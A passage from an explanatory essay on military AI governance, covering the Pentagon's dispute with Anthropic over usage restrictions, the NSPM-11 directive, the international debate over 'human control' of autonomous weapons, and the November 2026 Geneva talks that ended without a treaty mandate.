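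The Pentagon objected to a contract that restricted it more than the law did. NSPM-11 later made the government's case that soldiers need to be certain their tools will work and that accountability should run through elected leaders and the chain of command. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A company can reply that it knows better than its customers where its product fails, and that if it expects a model to misidentify people, it has good reason not to sell it for identifying them.

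The phrase "all lawful purposes" could include autonomous weapons, because American policy does not ban them. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's commentary. If those are the requirements of Directive 3000.09, the agreement doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each attack. Unless the agreement specifies the 2023 wording, the government could change the agreement's requirements by changing the directive.

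In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The following month, NSPM-11 required agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change one without the government's approval. It also required them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but these provisions would make a refusal like Anthropic's riskier for any supplier.

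Anthropic refused to allow a use that may not yet exist. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. American forces did use Anthropic's tools in the war against Iran, but people made the final decisions. Anthropic's restriction would therefore not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab.

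### The dispute over the word "control"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The draft text at the expert group's March 2026 session called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". More than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind, or one of meaningful human control, which would cover a weapon from design to use.

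The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The two phrases are similar, since "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate". The main difference is that "control" suggests a person can still influence what the weapon does. A commander who launches a weapon he can't recall may have exercised judgment and care, but it is harder to say he controls the attack. "Good faith" also shifts attention to the person's honesty. The officers who approved Lavender's targets after a brief look may have sincerely believed the list was accurate.

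According to the Lieber Institute's commentary, American diplomats in Geneva repeatedly argue that international humanitarian law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions. This is a reasonable objection to a treaty that only repeats the law. But the existing law doesn't specify how long a person must look at a target or whether a weapon needs a stop button, and states disagree about what it implies. A more detailed rule could settle some of these points.

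They also say that fixed standards would restrict American forces fighting enemies who ignore such standards. This argument is most convincing against a rule requiring approval of every attack, because jamming or a swarm of incoming missiles can make approval impossible. It is weaker against limits on area and duration, which a commander can set before launch and which need no radio link. The commentary itself suggests stricter control for high-risk functions and minimum procedures for review, which would let defensive systems react quickly.

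Finally, the diplomats say that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does. That is true in principle, but it does not tell a commander what to check beforehand. Investigators also find it easier to show that an officer broke a specific rule, such as a one-hour limit, than to show that her judgment was inappropriate.

The American government also argues that autonomy and AI can protect civilians. NSPM-11 states that AI, "when adopted appropriately", can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them. Precision doesn't help people whose home or school is on the target list by mistake, but it may spare those next door to a real target. A treaty could also preserve this benefit by allowing autonomous weapons that had passed public tests comparing them with human crews. Only a ban, or a rule requiring a person to approve each attack, would exclude a weapon that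 spared more civilians on its own.

Supporters of binding rules reply that the weapons raise new problems and that the technology is developing faster than diplomacy, as Brazil's ambassador complained in November. They can also point to the American changes of 2026. A president can order a new directive within 90 days, and the next president can replace it, whereas a treaty is harder to rewrite and protects civilians from more than one army.

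### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

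Accounts differ on which countries were responsible for the failure of the UN treaty talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian, says an overwhelming majority wanted a treaty and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, says the United States and Israel also opposed the proposed approach. Both accounts can be true if Russia held out longest against wording that the other two also disliked.

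The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

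The draft could be a detailed set of non-binding rules, or a binding protocol so vague that every government already complies. A binding protocol that required only good-faith judgment might change very little on the battlefield. Voluntary limits on targets, area and duration could protect more people if armed forces wrote them into their orders, though a government could drop them whenever they became inconvenient.

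Any member can block the result again in 2028. The states that want a treaty could then negotiate one elsewhere, as others did in the 1990s when this convention's members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty.
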